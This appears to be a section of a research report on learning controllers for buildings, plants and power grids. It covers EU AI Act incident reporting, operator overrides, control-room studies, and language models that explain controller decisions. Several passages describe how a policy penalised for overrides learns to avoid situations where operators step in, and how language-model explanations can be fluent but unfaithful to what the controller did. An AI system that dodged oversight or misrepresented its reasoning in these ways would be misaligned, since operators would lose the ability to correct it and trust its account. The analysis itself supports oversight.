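Four years of operation at ENEOS would be long enough to pass this test if the policy had never triggered an interlock and had never changed. The company's manager reports that the model has caused no problems, but this may not mean there were no interlock trips, and the company has replaced the policy at least once. A published count of trips would be more useful than another year of general statements that the model is working well.

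The shortcut works only for hazards that the interlock covers. A high-pressure switch does not stop a bedroom from getting cold or a compressor from starting too often. The interlock also has to be independent of the policy, because if both use the same thermometer, one fault can make both fail.

### Would Europe's AI law require a report?

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act seems to fit these cases. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* (2025), these include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

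According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, ten if it may have caused a death, and two for a widespread infringement. The Act as adopted in 2024 also sets a two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Almost certainly, none of the failures in the table above would qualify, because a breaker can be reset and a cold house can be reheated. "Irreversible" is also an odd test for infrastructure. Read literally, it could exclude a six-hour blackout because the power came back, unless the blackout also caused serious harm to people, property or the environment.

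Most learning controllers may fall outside the duty anyway. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* says that AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk when it serves as a safety component. Its example from cloud computing centres is a system that controls fire alarms, which is very different from one that adjusts fan speeds. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

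In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the provider determines the system's intended purpose. A company that sells a chiller controller to save energy therefore has a good argument that the controller is exempt.

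Despite that exemption, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider intended. A controller that sets voltages on a transmission grid could therefore qualify even if its only purpose is to reduce losses. Its vendor could argue that existing protection would prevent any harm. Better interlocks strengthen that argument and make it less likely that anyone outside the plant will hear how often the interlocks had to act.

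AI in machinery can fall outside Article 73, the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rule, for a separate reason. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July changes moved the EU's machinery rules to a different section of the Act's annex. Only a short list of the Act's articles applies to AI that is high-risk because of a product in that section, and Article 73 is not on the list. Any duty to report an incident involving such AI would have to come from other law.

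### When the duty starts

The reporting duty in Article 73 will realistically start to apply to grid and heating controllers on 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify infrastructure systems as high-risk take effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. Article 73 is not among the listed exceptions, but until the classification rules start, the duty has no infrastructure systems to apply to. For AI in regulated products, the classification rules start on 2 August 2028.

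Controllers installed before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This wording is a poor fit for software that learns, because a policy that retrains every night may behave quite differently after a year, yet its owner could argue that the design, which includes the retraining, has stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline might apply to some city-owned heating networks.

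Not all of the people who would receive the reports are in place either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that the final guidance on Article 73 was still unpublished that summer, and that only a few countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

The draft guidance would also remove most infrastructure incidents from Article 73 reporting. Latham & Watkins explain that operators covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under their sector's own rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a cybersecurity law is a poor fit for a controller that has learned to run a heating network badly without any hack or computer failure.

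Accident rules for plants and grids generally require reports for outcomes such as an injury, a chemical release or a loss of supply, so they should cover a disaster whatever software caused it. But the report may not identify a learned policy as the source of a bad setpoint, which would make the case hard to find later.

### Why so little comes out voluntarily

Without a duty to report, vendors and owners have mostly incentives to stay silent. A vendor that publishes its fallback count gives competitors a number to quote, while competitors that publish nothing appear to have no failures. An owner may worry about tenants, insurers or customers, and may not want to describe the weak points of a working plant. Contracts can restrict what either side discloses. Blame is often unclear, since a bad command may come from somebody else's faulty sensor.

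Researchers have different incentives, but they also often leave problems unreported, because a list of fallbacks makes a result less impressive. Even the summary tables in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues have no column for complaints, fallbacks or interlock trips, though they list each trial's building, equipment, test length, objective and result. Khabbazi and colleagues do ask future teams to report more about the difficulties of deployment.

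Many problems probably go unreported without anyone concealing them. When a chiller plant returns to its old rules for an afternoon and the building stays cool, the fallback has worked and there is no accident to report. These fallbacks are still the best available evidence of how often the policy gets into trouble, because they happen far more often than accidents.

Publishing that evidence would take little work. A team could report how many hours its policy was in control, the number and causes of fallbacks, and how often an interlock acted. Ali and colleagues already write every abnormal event to a single file, so an auditor can confirm a claim of zero errors by checking that the file is empty. But the file can include only the kinds of events its programmers thought to count as abnormal. A similar file in the Belgian house might well have been empty when the breaker tripped, because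 the safety filter was checking the wrong kind of power.

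## Why do operators accept, override or switch off a learning controller?

A learning controller can fail even when all the equipment works, because the person on shift can switch it off. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* reports a view from its 2023 workshop that a few complaints from occupants, or one frustrated building operator, can end a project however much energy it saves. Earlier vendors promised to "optimise" buildings and often failed, so operators now distrust the word.

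These are the opinions of people who research or sell advanced control, and nobody counted how many projects ended this way. Operators are not the only obstacle. Siemens wound down its MPC work for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls disbanded its team around 2019. The workshop paper gives the lack of a clearly demonstrated business case as the main reason.

The evidence comes from interviews and a few small control-room studies. Logs of overrides would be better, but Google and Trane published no count of them, and ENEOS reported no manual takeovers in its first 35 days of closed-loop control.

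### Three control rooms

The largest experiment used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, gave 47 people three 15- to 18-minute scenarios in which equipment such as a pressure controller failed. Everyone had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and one group also had a suggestion box. For the box, a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and the right procedure, and an RL policy proposed the exact value to enter. If that value fell outside the range the expert model supported, the box showed only the range.

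The group with advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and faced fewer alarms. But both groups recovered the plant about equally well, and the group with advice was less aware of what the plant was doing, although the paper's abstract reports increased awareness. When a second critical alarm arrived and alarms piled up, which is when operators would most need help, the group with advice had trouble following it precisely and recovering the plant. The results are rough, and even the stated group sizes, 23 and 25, do not add up to the total of 47.

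An expert might ignore advice that brings no clear benefit. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US with a neural network that recommends how to keep a power grid within its limits if a component fails. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, solved each scenario with and without the recommendations. He often disregarded them, and they made no clear difference to his speed or the number of actions he took. His heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort early in the task when he had them.

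The participant distrusted the tool partly because it identified equipment by bus number. Operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before using it. The tool's advice also differed from normal practice. One participant can't show how common such distrust is, and his may have been justified, because the team found serious gaps in what the tool considered.

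Operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT were more positive about GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It uses optimisation rather than a learned policy, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as leaving the operator in full control. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues studied all eight senior operators who use it in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025). The operators completed the set tasks with little help, and their answers about trust in AI support averaged 69 out of 100.

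Three of the eight also rated the tool's usability at 92 and its workload at zero. The team had picked two of the three because they did best in the earlier tasks. The workload rating of zero suggests that the test was much easier than a difficult night in the control room.

### The work of checking

Operators have little time to check a controller's advice. *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems* (2016) draws on interviews with ten building operators at five institutions that together managed more than 870 buildings, or about 170 per institution. If a controller in advisory mode made one recommendation per building every five minutes, staff responsible for 170 buildings would have to review about 49,000 recommendations a day.

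Even one plant can produce too many recommendations for an operator to handle. Under ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms, an average of about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. A recommendation every five minutes would add twelve demands an hour on the operator's attention. Google's operators complained about the effort of handling recommendations before the company moved to direct control. By contrast, ENEOS's six months in advisory mode required a review only every 15 minutes.

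Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the controller improves. It pays only if

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of following wrong advice > cost of checking

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and following it costs €500. Checking each recommendation would then save 50 cents on average, which is about what a minute of an operator's time costs. At four recommendations an hour, each operator would see a wrong one about once in 31 eight-hour shifts. After a month of good advice, many people would approve the next recommendation with barely a glance. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore protect the plant much less than it appears to.

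### Strange behaviour, blame and lost practice

Lademann and colleagues expect operators to be less willing to accept a policy that runs the plant in unfamiliar ways, even if it performs well, but they did not measure this. The Darmstadt policy, for example, constantly used its storage tank. Explaining a single command may not help much if the whole way of running the plant looks wrong to operators.

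Operators have good reason to be suspicious of a learning controller. It can issue an odd command because it has found a saving or because a sensor is broken, and for the first few minutes the two may look the same on the screen.

Engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that ordinary schedules imitating model predictive control (MPC) kept much of its energy saving with far less complexity. MPC had cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40% over 31 days of mostly mild weather, and the facilities staff then programmed the schedules to imitate it. The same could work for some learned policies, with staff writing the pattern in a policy's actions as a rule that they can read and change.

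Operators can also have an incentive to switch the controller off. Suppose it saves the building's owner €350 a week but causes one angry phone call, which the operator has to take. Few people will blame the operator for energy that the old rules waste, but it is harder to explain why an unfamiliar controller stayed on while the rooms got cold. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists liability and the need for an audit trail among the main barriers to adoption, alongside trust and the work of connecting old systems.

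Leaving the controller on gives operators less practice at manual control, which could gradually weaken the manual fallback at ENEOS. Adjusting the two valves there every 15 minutes means about 35,000 rounds of adjustments a year. If the controller ran 99% of the time, operators would do about 350 of those rounds, many of them when something had already gone wrong. None of the three control-room studies lasted long enough to measure how quickly operators lose skill.

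### What an override teaches the controller

Suppose a policy lowers the temperature of the heating water on 100 days. On 80 of them the building stays warm. On the other 20, the operator sees that rooms are about to get cold and raises the water temperature in time.

If the engineers delete the 20 overridden days, their data contain 80 low settings and no cold rooms. If they keep those days but record the policy's command instead of the operator's, the data contain 100 low settings and no cold rooms. In both cases the policy learns that the low setting is safe, although without the operator it would have left rooms cold one day in five. Recording the command that the equipment carried out removes the false entries, but it doesn't show how cold the rooms would have become without the override.

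Occupants cause the same problem when they change their own thermostats. Someone in a cold office turns the thermostat up, the local control loop opens the heating valve wider, and the room warms. If the log leaves out the thermostat change, the policy will associate the cooler water it supplied with a warm room. People also block vents or trick the sensor, and no log records that.

An obvious remedy is to treat each override as a complaint and subtract a penalty from the reward. But operators also override good decisions. Suppose an unfamiliar setting saves €10 when nobody touches it, the operator overrides it 40% of the time, and each override loses the saving and costs the policy a penalty of €20:

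expected reward = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

The policy will stop using a sound setting and return to what the operator is used to. A better log would record the proposed command, the executed command and the operator's reason, so that engineers can tell whether the operator stepped in because the room was cold or because the command was surprising.

Some learning algorithms, unlike standard Q-learning, estimate the value of the next state from the action actually taken there, which may be the operator's. If interventions lower the reward, a policy trained this way learns to avoid conditions in which the operator tends to step in, whether or not the operator was right to do so.

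Overrides can also inflate the measured saving if the days they cover are left out. Suppose the policy saves 15% of energy on 24 days of a 30-day month, and the operator returns to the old rules on the six hardest days. Without those six days, the measured saving is 15%. Over the whole month, the building saved only 12% if every day would have used the same energy under the old rules, and less if the hard days use more.

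### Do explanations help, and is acceptance the right goal?

The evidence that explanations raise acceptance is weak. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who found the advice easier to understand were also more aware of the plant's condition, and those who trusted it more reacted faster. But Abbas and colleagues highlighted correlations above 0.4. With about two dozen people receiving advice, chance alone produces a correlation that large, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and the team compared dozens of measures. People who coped well may also have rated the system more favorably afterwards.

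Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making their tool more transparent might not be enough, and that developers should also improve its advice. None of the three studies gave an explanation to some people and withheld it from others, so they can't show what effect explanations have.

Raising acceptance is the wrong goal, because an operator can do better by rejecting some recommendations. Suppose that out of 100 recommendations, 90 would save €10 each and ten would cost €200 each. An operator who accepts all of them loses €1,100. One who accepts 60 of the good ones and one of the bad ones gains €400, with an acceptance rate of only 61%.

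A useful test would include bad advice and measure how often people reject it. The formaldehyde experiment treated the RL policy's suggestions as optimal and counted any departure as human error. The TenneT study did not include a poor plan, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. Their tool shows several plans with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is a sensible way to discourage blind trust, but whether it helps operators catch a bad plan is untested.

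### A language model as interpreter

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of large language models in heating and cooling operations, published between 2023 and March 2026. They favour using these models as a layer around conventional controllers. A language model can explain what an MPC or RL controller is doing, translate an operator's request into settings, or suggest occasional tuning, while the controller makes the decisions. In a simulated test, one such system cost one to three cents per tuning suggestion.

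This would address some of the problems above. An operator could ask why the tank is charging, or tell the controller that a tenant is holding an event on Saturday. The model could also match cryptic sensor names to equipment, so the grid engineer would have had less to translate. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a similar tool for grid operators, in which AI agents turn a request into simulations and summarise the results.

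The evidence is still weak. Neubauer and colleagues judged none of the 66 studies ready for industry and only three close to it. Of the 15 that dealt mainly with control, 12 used only simulation. The main exception ran in a real office for about seven and a half weeks and reported energy savings of 47.9%, but small, short tests often produce large figures. A study of a hospital's chillers reported a gain of 1.9% over an expert's policy. The paper describes it as a field study, but the evaluation ran in a simulator calibrated to the plant.

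Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The review therefore probably understates what language models can now do, but better models still need field tests.

The review's most important warning is that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning they don't match how the controller actually chose its action. One fault-diagnosis model named faults almost perfectly but could still give the wrong cause. A fluent interpreter could therefore make operators trust a poor controller more. Engineers can test for this by asking the interpreter what the controller would do if one reading changed, then changing that reading in a simulator to see whether the answer was right.

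Neubauer and colleagues want hard limits and a fallback outside the language model, human review of anything that affects safety, and a log of prompts, outputs and overrides. They also point out that suppliers can update hosted models without notice. The explanations of a building's control policy could then change even though the policy itself is frozen.

### What the rules require before handover

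The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every action of an infrastructure controller, so closed-loop control is still allowed.

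Like the reporting duty, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* treats the Act as requiring human oversight for power grids because they are critical infrastructure. That is too broad, because a controller that only saves energy will probably be exempt, as it is from reporting.

The word "approval" can also suggest more outside scrutiny than there is, because providers of high-risk infrastructure systems normally carry out the assessment themselves before the system goes on the market.

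Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance, covered them in the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption could cover a policy that retrains every night within fixed limits and must pass the same tests each time. It is less clear whether a provider can determine in advance what a neural network will learn next winter. A provider that specifies only the training procedure, with no bounds on the resulting behaviour, has a weak case for the exemption.

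In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. The guidance is voluntary but covers a wider range of controllers than the Act's high-risk rules. It advises owners to test AI before connecting it to live equipment, keep people responsible for important decisions, and maintain a way to run the plant without AI. It also warns that staff can lose manual skills, and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It recommends continued monitoring and validation for models that change or become outdated, but leaves owners to decide when a retrained controller needs new approval.

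Functional-safety standards are stricter, but they mainly cover the protective systems around a controller. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the top three of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in more detail. One of its categories is AI outside a safety function that can affect it indirectly, which fits a supervisory controller that pushes a plant towards its interlock more often. The report offers guidance rather than requirements that a product can be certified against.

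IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change to safety software before making it, and then to repeat the affected checks. They cannot realistically do this for a policy that updates itself every night, so an owner who wants nightly learning has to keep the policy out of the interlocks.
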